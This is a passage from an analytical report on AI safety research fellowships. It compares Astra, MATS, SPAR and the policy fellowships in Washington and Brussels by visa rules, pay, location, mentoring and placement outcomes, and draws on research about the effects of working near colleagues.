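| Attendance | At least 3 days a week in Berkeley | Full-time in Berkeley, or in a London office for UK-based fellows; remote only in rare cases |
| Payment | No stipend; housing, travel and meals covered | $8,400 a month |
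| Visa help | Guidance | Support for J-1, or for F-1 students with CPT or OPT |

Astra's mentors come from organizations that hire or fund fellows. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 34 strategy and governance mentors, 13 of whom work at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. A fellow who hopes to start an organization can therefore have lunch with grantmakers, which is hard to arrange from abroad.

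### What visa guidance amounts to

The only visa help Constellation offers Visiting Fellows is guidance, which may be enough for many of them. Visiting Fellows typically have an employer at home and bring their own research, and a US host is allowed to pay the costs Constellation covers for a business visitor. The program therefore fits the visitor rules much better than MATS did when its fellows came on ESTA.

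The length of stay still matters, because three calendar months can be 92 days, two more than ESTA allows. A six-month stay would need at least a B-1 visa. Constellation may also arrange a paid residency for people who can't afford to come without a stipend, but that would bring back the problem of a visitor receiving US pay.

Astra needs to offer more than visa guidance because it pays a stipend and lasts five months. Constellation supports J-1 visas and also accepts F-1 students with OPT or full-time CPT, if the university official responsible for student visas approves. It doesn't name a J-1 sponsor in either call for applications. A job site that reposted Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* (2025) advertisement labeled it "H-1B", although the advertisement offered only "visa support", so such listings can be unreliable.

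Astra has changed in much the same way as MATS. Constellation planned the first cohort for January 8 to April 1, 2024, a period of 85 days, which is within the ESTA limit. It recommended the people it invited for $15,000 grants from AI Safety Support, a charity that it described as Australian and that also funded MATS fellows. Money from abroad is easier to reconcile with the visitor rules than a US stipend, though Constellation didn't connect the grants to visas.

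Some mentors on Astra's page work at Anthropic and OpenAI and take part through their companies' own fellowships, which run in collaboration with Constellation. An applicant who needs a J-1 presumably could not work with the Anthropic mentors, because Anthropic's fellowship requires work authorization.

### Mentor time

Astra's formal mentoring is a weekly meeting, which could happen just as well by video call. The argument for an office is that fellows can ask quick questions during the rest of the week without scheduling a call. Before the first cohort, Constellation told applicants that most advisors would often work from its office, but that each would decide when and how to meet their fellows.

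The best evidence that sitting near colleagues brings more teaching comes from software engineers. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) measured how many comments engineers at a large online retailer received in mandatory code reviews. Before the pandemic, engineers whose whole team sat in one building got 23.9% more comments than those whose team was split between two buildings on the same campus. When the offices closed in 2020 and everyone became equally distant, the gap narrowed by 18.3%, which is the estimate of how much proximity had added.

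Young and recently hired engineers gained the most, which is encouraging for fellowships, since most fellows are new to the field. After the company asked people to return to the office three days a week, engineers on co-located teams also became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs, relative to those on distributed teams.

Two other results matter for where programs put people. A ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states away, so living in Berkeley may do little for a fellow whose mentor works in another office. When one distant colleague joined a team, feedback fell even among the people who still sat together, probably because the team moved its meetings online. This gives Constellation a reason to turn down remote participants that is unrelated to their ability. Unfortunately, turning them down falls hardest on people who can't get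 a visa.

Proximity also has a downside for mentors. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, and an AI safety researcher who mentors a fellow sitting nearby may similarly finish less of their own research, at least in the short run.

A fellow and a mentor work together less closely than two engineers who share code every day, so the 18.3% doesn't transfer directly. Surveys of fellows suggest that a mentor's attention matters a great deal wherever the mentor works. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, and 72 replied (46%). Of these, 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value. The less valuable mentors were generally those with very little time or less experience. A remote mentor with five free hours a week could therefore easily be better than a busy one in the same office.

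### Chance meetings

In the same survey, 82% gave their peers that rating, and 63% of respondents met a research collaborator through MATS. Fellows can't easily know how many collaborators they would have found without the program. Researchers who study scientists have addressed this problem by finding cases where scientists didn't choose whom they met.

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues studied about 400 researchers at Harvard and its hospitals who had to attend an evening event before they could apply for a medical imaging grant. The organizers randomly assigned each researcher to one of twelve rooms, where people spent 90 minutes presenting ideas on posters and walking around. Pairs in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs in different rooms.

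The session raised the share of pairs who applied jointly from 0.16% to 0.28%. A room of 35 people contains 595 pairs, so this amounts to about 1.7 joint applications per room instead of one. The estimate is imprecise, and in some versions of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level. But the session lasted only 90 minutes, and the participants already worked for the same group of institutions. Several months of shared lunches might have a much larger effect.

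The evidence on longer stays comes from the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move in five waves over 17 years, starting in 1997. The moves often came at short notice and with little regard to where the scientists wanted to go. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, found that moving next to each other made two labs 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. The effect came mostly from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other.

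When the labs later moved apart, they were not significantly less likely to collaborate, which is probably the best argument for a temporary fellowship. If people mainly need to be in the same place to find collaborators, a fellow can spend five months in Berkeley, go home to Nairobi or Warsaw, and keep working with the people they met. But their joint work may suffer, since labs that moved apart produced fewer highly cited papers together. Catalini also cautions that shorter periods together may be less effective than those in the study.

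Research suggests that colleagues also shape what people work on. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) surveyed authors in 15 fields about how much particular references had influenced their papers. Work by someone at the same institution had the most influence, especially when its topic was far from the author's own. Influence was much lower when the other researcher was only in the same city. This is a correlation, and people may choose institutions where they already admire someone's work, but it is consistent with the engineering study's finding that the building matters more than the city.

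People might learn fewer new ideas at Constellation's office because nearly everyone there works on AI safety. *Engineering Serendipity*, by Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, followed scientists for six years after a symposium and found that sharing knowledge spread concepts between people with some intellectual overlap, but reduced the spread between people in the same field. Boudreau and colleagues found their largest effect on collaboration among researchers in the same clinical area. The two results are compatible, since people can easily find a collaborator in their own field but learn fewer new ideas from them. Constellation's mix of policy researchers and machine learning engineers may help new ideas spread.

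### References, trial work and hiring

Astra asks applicants for at least two references and encourages them to include someone from the Constellation network if they can. Contacts therefore help people get into the program as well as find work after it, and applicants who have never visited a hub are less likely to have those contacts.

Mentors' references matter after a fellowship ends. In MATS's analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, 21 of 123 respondents credited a reference from their mentor for the program's effect on them, and 24 credited professional connections. More people named better skills (32) or a stronger résumé (30). The survey was voluntary and had no comparison group, so MATS treats the results as an upper bound. None of these benefits strictly requires an office. For example, a mentor can write an honest reference for someone they know only from calls.

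A fellowship also works as a long job trial. Michael Chen worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, mentored Aryan Bhatt, who now runs a team there and mentors Astra fellows. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on what became the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, then co-founded the AI Futures Project. Constellation chose these examples for its own page, so they are weak evidence of how often fellowships lead to jobs.

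Working in person might make such trials more informative, because remote juniors often get narrower tasks. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) analyzed contribution statements from about 90,000 papers. When all the authors worked in the same city, any two had about a 34% chance of both helping to conceive the research, regardless of the gap in their citation counts. When they worked in different cities, the chance was 33% for two authors with similar citation counts but 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. Junior researchers on remote teams therefore more often ran experiments or analyzed data that others had planned.

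Constellation wrote in its 2026 case for the strategy stream that the organizations it hosts look for strong strategic thinking and high agency when hiring, and often find these lacking even in people from established programs. A fellow who only runs someone else's experiments has few chances to show either.

Lin and colleagues are better known for a broader claim, based on 20 million papers and 4 million patents, that remote teams produce fewer breakthroughs. They call a paper disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the research it built on. As the distance between authors rose from zero to more than 600 kilometers, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%. But after they accounted for differences in field, period, team size and individual authors, the shares were 20.4% and 19.5%. Remote teams' papers also got more citations. The data on papers end in 2020, so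 they mostly describe teams that worked before video calls became routine. The effect on juniors is a better argument for bringing people across the world than the effect on breakthroughs.

### Astra's placement figure

Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety roles, at employers including Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. It planned for a cohort of about 20 people. If 20 took part, "over 80%" means at least 17, and each person accounts for five percentage points.

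In 2025 Constellation advertised that over 80% had "transitioned to full-time roles at top AI safety organizations", but in its 2026 calls it counts people who are "now working" in the field. The later wording would also cover someone who already had a safety job before Astra.

Selection is the bigger problem, because the people admitted would often find work in the field without the program. Applicants to the empirical stream go through a screening, a coding test, reference checks, work tests and an interview, much as they would for a job. In the strategy stream, Constellation also invites people with several years of full-time safety work and alumni of programs such as MATS, so two fellowships may later count the same job as their own success.

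Comparisons with other cities don't help much, because the programs select different people and define a relevant job differently. For example, LASR Labs' 90% placement rate doesn't show that London is a better location than Berkeley.

A fairer test would compare people who passed the same selection and then worked in different places. Constellation could do this with Astra's UK-based and remote fellows, though there may be too few of them to show much. Another test could compare accepted applicants who got to Berkeley with similar ones kept at home by visa delays. But people without a US visa have fewer jobs open to them, so any worse results might reflect immigration rules more than the lost months in the office.

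Constellation expects that spending five months there will help someone's career more than doing the same work elsewhere. It offers no data for this. The research on proximity makes this claim plausible, especially for people new to the field, but doesn't show how large the difference is.

### What remote programs offer instead

The largest remote alternative is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, in which mentees work part-time with a mentor for three months. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. Nobody needs a visa to join from home, and Kairos, which runs SPAR, had 309 mentees in 55 countries in autumn 2025. Mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week, but those with several mentees have to divide that time.

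SPAR also tries to replace the meetings that happen naturally in an office. In May 2025, it held an online demo day where mentees presented more than 45 projects, and a career fair that included METR, MATS and Constellation. Its mentors that spring included Redwood Research staff, so a mentee in Lagos could in principle get a reference from a Berkeley employer without leaving home and use it to apply to Astra.

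Kairos (2026) identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs, a figure it calls conservative. It used an AI agent to search for former participants, then checked each person by hand. The share of participants who took such jobs is probably well under one in five, because SPAR had at least 469 mentees in its two 2025 rounds alone, and the 80 also include people from the university groups that Kairos supports.

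That is lower than Astra's 80%, but SPAR takes students and people with full-time jobs, many of whom weren't planning to change careers within a few months, and many recent mentees haven't had time to. SPAR also costs far less per person. Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 people moved mainly because of its programs. It bases this partly on the fact that many had no contact with any other program, but it has no comparison group either.

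Remote programs are getting more selective. Larkin cites acceptance rates of about 3% to 10% for selective full-time programs and nearer 20% for part-time remote ones. SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected it to have well over 500 places. That is roughly one place for every twelve applications, so people who can't travel no longer have an easy alternative.

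AI Safety Camp, in which small teams work with a mentor for several weeks, has run both in person and online, but comparing the two can't settle whether meeting in person works better. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organizers commissioned, estimated that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. Arb Research had more confidence in its data from the later, virtual camps because the earlier, in-person camps took place when the field was smaller and mostly attracted people with a strong interest in it. One former participant guessed that the camp's encouragement to see oneself as a researcher would work 20 times better in person.

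Kairos has moved some way towards meeting in person. It took over a series of short workshops and concluded that they were among the most effective ways to develop talent, particularly for people who know about AI safety but haven't committed to working on it. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. This fits the Harvard and Jussieu results, where people needed to meet to start working together but could often continue remotely.

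Three months of remote research and a short workshop would also be much easier to arrange under US immigration rules than five months of paid research in Berkeley, though the entry bans would still keep some people out.

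## MATS in London and the choice to open in other cities

MATS also began in Berkeley, but over four years it has built up a second site in London. It now tells applicants that they can probably join from there if they can't get a US visa. MATS doesn't help with UK visas, though, so this option is only useful to people who can get into the UK on their own.

### From one city to two

The first full cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS. They worked online for five weeks and then in Berkeley for eight. The program has almost quadrupled in size since then.

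| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Main phase | Extension phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | Online, then Berkeley | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Online, then Berkeley (10 fellows remote) | London and Berkeley |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | Berkeley (5 fellows fully remote) | London by default |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | Berkeley by default, London for a few | London by default |
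| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | Mostly Berkeley, some in London | Berkeley, London or remote |

MATS first used London for its extension phase. In April 2023 it told applicants that the extension would probably be there, and in the call for the next cohort it made London the default.

MATS explained in a retrospective why it held its extension from April 1 to July 25, 2024 in London. London was the largest AI safety hub outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and some fellows had mentors in nearby time zones. Visitors could spend up to six months there doing independent research, while the US typically limited them to three. The extension lasted 116 days, which was too long for a US visit on an ESTA but well within the UK limit. Mentors also spend less time with fellows during the extension, so that phase was easier to move away from Berkeley.

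Of the 36 fellows on that extension, about 16 chose London, 4 chose Berkeley, and 16 worked remotely, the last group mostly for visa-related or personal reasons. Some remote fellows were already in the United States and preferred to live somewhere other than Berkeley. Of those who signed up for the London office, 17% spent little or no time there.

The office belonged to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workspace that MATS's two founders helped set up in 2023. In a funding proposal, LISA described London as the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. It also argued that many talented people in London wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. LISA had an incentive to make London sound attractive to funders, but MATS fellows gave similar reasons for staying away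 from Berkeley.

Some employers were also easier to meet in London. Before a 2023 career fair in Berkeley, MATS asked fellows which organizations they most wanted to see, but left out Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and GovAI because it knew of nobody from those organizations in Berkeley. The next year's extension fellows visited Google DeepMind's London office.

London has gained more employers since. CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* reports that Anthropic, which had about 200 people in London, has leased a building for around 800, and that OpenAI is also expanding its office. This growth may bring fellows more mentors than jobs, since Anthropic has said most of its full-time research roles require a move to San Francisco.

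The main phase was slower to expand to London. In March 2025 MATS (2025) described itself as operating in both Berkeley and London, but in its FAQ it told that summer's applicants to expect to work in Berkeley. London was for fellows whose mentors were in the UK and preferred to have them nearby, and for people who couldn't get a US visa in time. For summer 2026, MATS offered Berkeley, London or remote work, depending on what the mentor preferred. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS named both cities as the program's main locations.

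Most fellows still go to Berkeley. MATS's *Summer 2026* does not give exact numbers for each city, but the descriptions of mentors' projects give some idea of why. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, wanted its fellows in its Berkeley office but said it "might" take one in London. An applicant's city therefore depends heavily on which mentor picks them.

### Whom the London fallback helps

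In its FAQ for the summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts, MATS said it could support fellows in London if they couldn't get a US visa before the program started. In its current FAQ, MATS says only that it is "likely to be able to" do so.

The fallback works best for people who already live in the UK and have the right to work there. For example, the US entry ban prevents a Nigerian engineer in Manchester on a Graduate visa from getting a J-1, but she can work from the London office without any new paperwork. If she lived in Lagos, she would need a UK visa, which MATS wouldn't help her get, so she could come only if she qualified for one that doesn't require a sponsor, such as the High Potential Individual visa.

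A French or Australian fellow whose J-1 is delayed can enter the UK as a visitor with an online authorization, and the visitor rules allow research. However, visitors may accept only reasonable travel and living costs from a UK source, and MATS pays $19,200 for twelve weeks on top of housing, weekday meals and travel. This limit might not apply if MATS's US nonprofit pays the stipend. MATS also has a UK legal entity and doesn't specify which of the two pays fellows in London, so a fellow would need to ask.

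The people most likely to need London as a fallback often have the most trouble getting there. Citizens of most of the 39 countries on the US entry ban list need a visa even to visit the UK. India and China aren't on the list, but their citizens need visas for both the US and the UK.

Fellows may also not learn that they need the fallback until a few weeks before the program starts. Suppose a fellow gets a winter 2027 offer on November 13 and a US consulate refuses the visa on December 28. That leaves 22 days before the January 19 start, and a UK visit visa usually takes about three weeks after the appointment. Applying to both countries at once could be difficult, since each country may need the passport.

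The fallback doesn't work for the extension phase either. A visitor who arrived in London on January 19 could stay until about July 19, but a six-month extension starting in April would last until October. MATS also now pays extension fellows $7,680 a month for living costs and housing. That is much harder to present as a visitor's expenses than the outside grants that funded the 2024 extension.

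In 2024 MATS sent fellows to London partly because the UK let them stay longer than the US did. MATS now arranges J-1 visas that can cover both phases for fellows in Berkeley, while fellows in London have to find their own way to stay. A French fellow who wants a year at MATS is now probably better off in Berkeley, if they get the visa.

MATS has the same problem with its own staff. In *Program Manager* (2026), a July advertisement for a job in London, MATS told applicants that it was "currently not able to sponsor UK work visas" but would consider hybrid arrangements for people living in the EU.

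MATS might not need its own sponsor licence to help fellows, since LASR Labs seems to bring its fellows to London through an outside sponsor. MATS doesn't say why it hasn't done the same. Perhaps so few fellows choose London for the main phase that MATS hasn't yet found it worth the trouble. If the US stopped issuing J-1 visas to more nationalities, MATS would have a much stronger reason to use an outside sponsor.

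People who can't enter either country can only take part remotely, which MATS allows case by case, depending mostly on what the mentor wants.

### What a second site needs

A program that opens in a new city needs office space, housing and support for its fellows, and enough mentors nearby to justify opening there. It also needs a local legal entity if it employs staff there.

**Office space.** MATS used LISA's office for its extension phase, but the billing was awkward because each fellow needed a separate invoice. MATS now has space with Fora, a co-working company, so it doesn't have to run a building itself. As a rough guide to cost, LISA's proposal budgeted $1.22 million a year for its staff and a basic office for 120 researchers, or about $10,000 each. Subsidizing desks for individual researchers and new organizations raised the total to $2.28 million, or $19,000 each. Twelve weeks at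 that higher rate would cost about $4,400 per fellow if the office were full, and twice that if it were half empty.

**Support staff.** MATS's *Office Manager (London)* (2026) lists some of the work a second office requires, including key cards, meeting rooms, catering, furniture and arrivals. MATS offered £55,000 to £80,000 for the job. One person would have to do most of this work whether there were 20 fellows or 100, so the salary comes to at least £2,750 per fellow per year with 20 fellows and at least £550 with 100.

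Research managers meet fellows weekly to help them plan projects and get past problems, so their number has to grow with the cohort. During the 2024 extension, the London team had the equivalent of two full-time research managers. By late 2026, MATS's staff biographies listed eight research managers in London, along with people responsible for operations, the office, the extension program, communications and fellows' wellbeing.

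GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* gives a ratio of about 15 fellows per research manager. At that ratio, eight managers could support 120 fellows. MATS probably has fewer fellows than that in London, but its managers may work more closely with each one or also support remote fellows. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025) gives a range of 20 to 64 fellows for a team of three or four managers.

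Staff cost somewhat less in London than in Berkeley. MATS advertised the senior job at £105,000 to £130,000 in London and $160,000 to $200,000 in Berkeley. At the exchange rate LISA used, the London salary is about 17% lower.

A program can rent an office within weeks, but it can't quickly increase the number of senior researchers nearby who have time to mentor. London has Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but only a few MATS mentors were in the UK as late as 2025. Fellows in London whose mentors are in California have an office and peers, but they have to schedule meetings across an eight-hour time difference.

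MATS has a UK entity with its own directors, and in 2026 it set up UK benefits and pensions for its staff. The entity lets MATS employ people who already have the right to work in the UK, but sponsoring visas requires a separate licence.

MATS reduced the risk of opening in London by starting with the extension. Extension fellows needed less from their mentors and stayed for months, so the London office had staff, seminars and a community before many main-phase fellows arrived. Running three cohorts a year instead of two should also help, because the office will be empty for less time between cohorts. Recent extension cohorts of 70 to 80 fellows, spread across London, Berkeley and other cities, also help fill the desks.

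### The cost of splitting a cohort

Fellows have fewer chances to meet their peers when half of their cohort is in another country, and this loss is hard to measure. MATS reports that connections with peers had the largest effect on alumni years later. Two offices hold separate lunches, talks and social events. London held its first symposium, where fellows present their research at the end of the program, in 2026.

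London fellows now present to researchers and employers in London, which is useful for those who want to stay there but less useful for those who want to work at a Berkeley organization and are in London only because they didn't get a US visa.

The size of the loss depends on how many people are in each place. A fellow in an office with 40 others can still find collaborators, and research on co-location suggests that people in the same building matter most. A fellow in an office with five others has much less choice. If a program splits its cohort, it probably makes sense to place whole groups with their mentors in one city, as MATS mostly does, instead of sending individuals wherever their visas allow. The fallback moves fellows one at a time, which makes it harder to keep groups together.

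### The MATS Residency

In August 2026 MATS opened applications for the Residency, a longer program that requires people to be in an office for only a third of their time. MATS plans to accept up to 30 residents a year in three intakes, and each residency will last 6 to 24 months. Applications for the first intake closed on October 31, and those residents start in early 2027.

The pay is much higher than a fellow's. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* gives a range of $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus computing with no preset limit and up to $25,000 for relocation, which can include a partner and children. Residents choose their own research and can apply to one of three tracks:

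- **Bridge** is for experienced people who are moving into AI safety from another field or are temporarily unable to take a job in it.
- **Anchor** is a two-year research post for people who don't want a PhD or postdoc.
- **Incubation** is for people starting a new research agenda or organization.

Residents can do their in-person time in London, Berkeley or Washington and move between the offices. The in-person third comes to two months of a six-month residency or eight months of a two-year one. MATS doesn't assign a base office or restrict where residents spend the rest of their time. A researcher with young children in Warsaw might therefore manage a few stays of several weeks, even if five months in Berkeley would be impossible.

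Shorter stays don't remove the need for a visa. The benefits include pensions and paid leave for "employees", so residents look more like staff than visitors. Someone on ESTA couldn't earn a US salary for working in the Berkeley office, even for two months.

MATS promises visa support to residents relocating from abroad, and asks about work authorization only for planning. It isn't clear how this would work in London, because a month before the Residency opened, MATS couldn't sponsor UK work visas for its own staff. MATS may have found a sponsor since then, or it may plan to send people who need one to the United States. Applicants who prefer London and need a visa should ask MATS about this before they choose an office.

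MATS also treats visa trouble as a good reason to apply. On its form for the Bridge track, it lists "timing, visa, or hiring constraints" as possible reasons. For example, an alumnus who has a job offer from a Berkeley lab but can't get an H-1B until the following October could keep doing safety research in the Residency while waiting.

The Residency won't replace the fellowship for most people, because even the Bridge track is for those who already have a record of research. Applicants don't need a PhD, but they need two referees and a sample of their best work. A talented beginner who can't get to Berkeley would find the Residency harder to get into than the fellowship.

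### Smaller hubs

To reach people who cannot attend in either Berkeley or London, MATS or another program would need to choose a city with different immigration rules, but most of the smaller hubs have fewer mentors and employers.

Cambridge, where ERA runs its fellowship, has the fewest disadvantages, since it is about an hour from London by train. MATS lists it among the places near its London office. A fellow in Cambridge can go to London for a talk or an interview, and a London mentor can visit for the day. But the same UK visa rules apply in both cities, so opening in Cambridge wouldn't make the program accessible to any new nationality. It might still help with visas if a university were willing to act as host, because universities can sponsor Government Authorised Exchange workers directly.

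Lisbon would make more difference to Europeans. EU citizens can live and work in Portugal without a visa, but they need permission to work in London or Berkeley. An office there would help the people MATS can employ only on a hybrid basis in London. Brazilians can also visit Portugal for up to 90 days without a visa, which is long enough for a twelve-week main phase but not for an extension. They would still face the usual questions about payment. Lisbon would have few local mentors, so it might work better for the extension phase or for short workshops, with mentors flying in.

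Hubs in Asia and the Pacific mostly reach people who already have the right to live there. The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship could suit someone in Singapore who can't leave a family or a job for Berkeley. Sydney AI Safety can't help with visas, so it is mainly useful to Australians and to New Zealanders, who can live and work there. An Indian applicant would need a visa for Singapore or Australia too, so neither program is a substitute for Berkeley.

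An office in India would avoid that problem. In MATS's survey at the end of its 2024 extension, between 30% and 50% of the 16 respondents raised visa or location problems, including the lack of a local research community in places such as India. A fellowship in Bangalore would give Indian researchers peers without requiring a visa. However, the first cohorts would depend on mentors in other countries, and fellows would still need a visa to take most of the jobs that follow.

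Programs can also drop cities. In 2025 MATS named four hubs where fellows could spend the extension: Boston, London, Berkeley and Washington. Boston is no longer on the list, although fellows can still work there remotely if their mentor agrees. A program can easily drop a hub with a few desks and no program staff, but this would be a serious problem for a fellow who had chosen the city because of a visa tied to it.

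## Washington fellowships and the citizenship requirement

Programs in Berkeley and London bring people from abroad partly so that they can meet potential employers. In Washington, many policy fellows hope to work for the US government, which mostly hires US citizens. A foreign fellow could impress officials at the Commerce Department and still have almost no chance of a job there. The main fellowships that prepare people for US policy careers don't sponsor visas.

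### Which policy jobs a non-citizen can take

Most permanent federal jobs are in the competitive service, which recruits by open competition. To hire a non-citizen into it, an agency must satisfy three sets of rules. Immigration law must allow the person to work. Spending law must allow the agency to pay them, and according to the Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment*, it bars payment to most non-citizens, with exceptions such as some posts outside the continental United States. An executive order also restricts appointing non-citizens to these jobs, and individual agencies may have their own limits.

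Federal agencies can sometimes hire a non-citizen when no qualified citizen is available, or for certain positions outside the competitive service, according to GoGovernment's *International Students, Permanent Residents, Undocumented Students*. Some also hire permanent residents. Jobs involving classified information require a security clearance, which the government generally gives only to citizens. US Policy Careers, which publishes career advice, considers citizenship a bigger barrier than the clearance.

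Congress is more flexible because its offices set many of their own hiring policies. Green card holders can get some staff jobs there, though 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that their status makes those jobs even harder to get. Think tanks are private employers, so many hire anyone with work authorization. Those that count as nonprofit research organizations can also petition for an H-1B without entering the annual lottery.

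| Status | Federal agencies | Congress | Think tanks | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Green card holder | A few posts | Some offices | Yes | Generally no |
| Temporary work visa | Almost never | Rarely | Yes, if the think tank sponsors the visa | No |
| F-1 student | Almost never | Rarely | With CPT or OPT | No |

Moving to a higher status in this table is slow. A green card holder can apply for citizenship after three to five years, but getting from a student visa to citizenship can take more than a decade, and some people never get a green card. An organizer who wants alumni in government within a year or two can't count on their status changing in time.

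Foreign researchers can also work as associates at some federal laboratories, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing center, CAISI, has made this harder. *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (Physics Today, February 2026) reported that NIST would limit non-citizens to three years, including time already spent there. A spokesperson told Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) that the changes were partly about "minimizing risk to the nation".

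### Why Open Philanthropy did not expect to sponsor visas

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, created a technology policy fellowship that placed people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. When asked about visas, the organizers said much of the program's value came from starting fellows on careers that would include time in the US government. Because many of the most influential government jobs required citizenship, they focused on citizens and people with "a plausible pathway to" citizenship. They also cited legal and organizational constraints, and thought it unlikely that they would sponsor visas even if they ran more rounds.

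Non-citizens who already had work authorization could still apply. The organizers expected think tank placements to be the easiest for them to get, because executive branch offices were generally hesitant about non-citizens and congressional offices might prefer citizens.

This reasoning supports choosing people who are likely to become citizens, and they aren't always the people who can work in the United States now. A Ghanaian graduate with an OPT permit meets a work authorization rule even if citizenship is ten years away. An Irish researcher engaged to an American may well become a citizen sooner, but can't join until authorized to work. Programs probably use work authorization because it is much easier to check than someone's long-term prospects.

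### What the current fellowships require

The Horizon Fellowship offers the same three kinds of placement. Since 2022 the Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and it planned to place another 35 in 2026. Fellows in the 2027 cohort must be eligible to work in the United States and live in the Washington area, according to a notice from Rutgers.

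Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives Horizon's timetable. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November 2026. Fellows then train remotely and part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. That leaves about six months between the offer and the move, compared with the nine to eleven weeks MATS gives its winter fellows. Horizon would have time to arrange J-1 visas, so the timetable doesn't explain the citizenship requirement.

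The level of the fellowship also affects what non-citizens can do:

- **Junior fellows** typically have less than three years of experience and no PhD. They spend six months at a think tank, at a base salary of $78,000.
- **Fellows** typically have at least three years of experience or a PhD. They spend 12 months at a think tank, in Congress or in the executive branch, for $130,000.
- **Senior fellows** typically have at least 12 years of experience. They have the same choice of hosts and earn $190,000 or more.

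The junior level could suit a recent foreign graduate on OPT quite well, since think tanks are the hosts most open to non-citizens and six months fits easily within a year of OPT. The higher levels are harder because a second term can extend a placement to two years.

Horizon pays its fellows while the host directs their work. The spending law covers the pay of government employees, so it might not bar a non-citizen from a placement that Horizon funds. The law would still apply if the agency later wanted to employ them.

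Horizon's Career Accelerator is the clearest sign that the concern is later jobs. It runs online from September to May, so nobody needs a US visa to take part from home. Yet according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), Horizon can't sponsor visas and generally expects applicants to have US work authorization already, though it will consider exceptional international candidates.

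GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* keeps the 2026 rule on work authorization and gives no reason for it. The fellowship does not require citizenship, so green card holders can attend. Full-time researchers at Washington think tanks and government staffers may also be able to join part-time. GovAI says cohorts have about 20 people. It also runs a free 12-week evening program for people who already work in US policy, which takes five hours a week and is even harder for someone abroad to attend.

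GovAI's London and Washington fellowships have the same winter dates, January 18 to April 9, and the same selection process. But a Brazilian with no work authorization in either country can apply only to London, where GovAI can sponsor a visa. The Washington program is about "American AI governance" and how the US political system shapes it, while GovAI describes the London program as covering AI governance generally. A foreign fellow in London could also realistically apply for a government job at the UK AI Security Institute, which advertises that it can work with "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles.

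Foreigners can still get into Washington policy work through other programs. IAPS, a think tank, ran a three-month AI policy fellowship in summer 2026 that paid $15,000 to $22,000 and could be done in Washington or remotely. MATS, which helps with J-1 visas, encourages some fellows to spend their extensions in Washington.

### Brussels and the EU's citizenship rule

Citizenship also restricts hiring in Brussels, where the European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act through its AI Office. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts in 2027, subject to budget. Some were for specialists in AI safety, including people who test models or study loss of control. Every candidate had to be a citizen of an EU member state, regardless of where they lived, and know a second EU language.

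Brussels is the easiest hub for someone from Poland or Portugal because an EU passport gives them both the right to work there and access to these jobs. British citizens lost both when the UK left the EU, so a British alumnus of GovAI's London fellowship can't apply to the AI Office unless they also hold an EU passport.

Talos Network runs the main AI policy fellowship in Brussels. Fellows take an eight-week online course, spend a week in Brussels and, in many cases, complete a paid placement of four to six months at a think tank or similar organization. Talos has a "strong preference" for EU citizens because many of the most important jobs in EU institutions are open only to them. Open Philanthropy gave the same reason, but Talos treats EU citizenship as a preference and tells people who don't meet every criterion to apply anyway.

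The placement is the difficult part for someone from outside the EU. An American could attend the week in Brussels as a visitor, but would need permission to work during the placement, which lasts several months. According to Opportunities for Youth (2024), Talos could not sponsor visas for placements for its 2025 cohort, though it would consider exceptional candidates from outside the EU with three years' experience. Brussels fellowships in other fields have similar rules. For example, the School for Moral Ambition's *Food Transition* requires full-time fellows to be eligible to live and work in Belgium.

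A funder's nationality can matter too. In an appeal for donations, Talos said that some government institutions can't or won't accept fellows funded entirely by one US donor. It wanted to raise €200,000 from other sources, enough for ten six-month placements at its estimate of €20,000 each.

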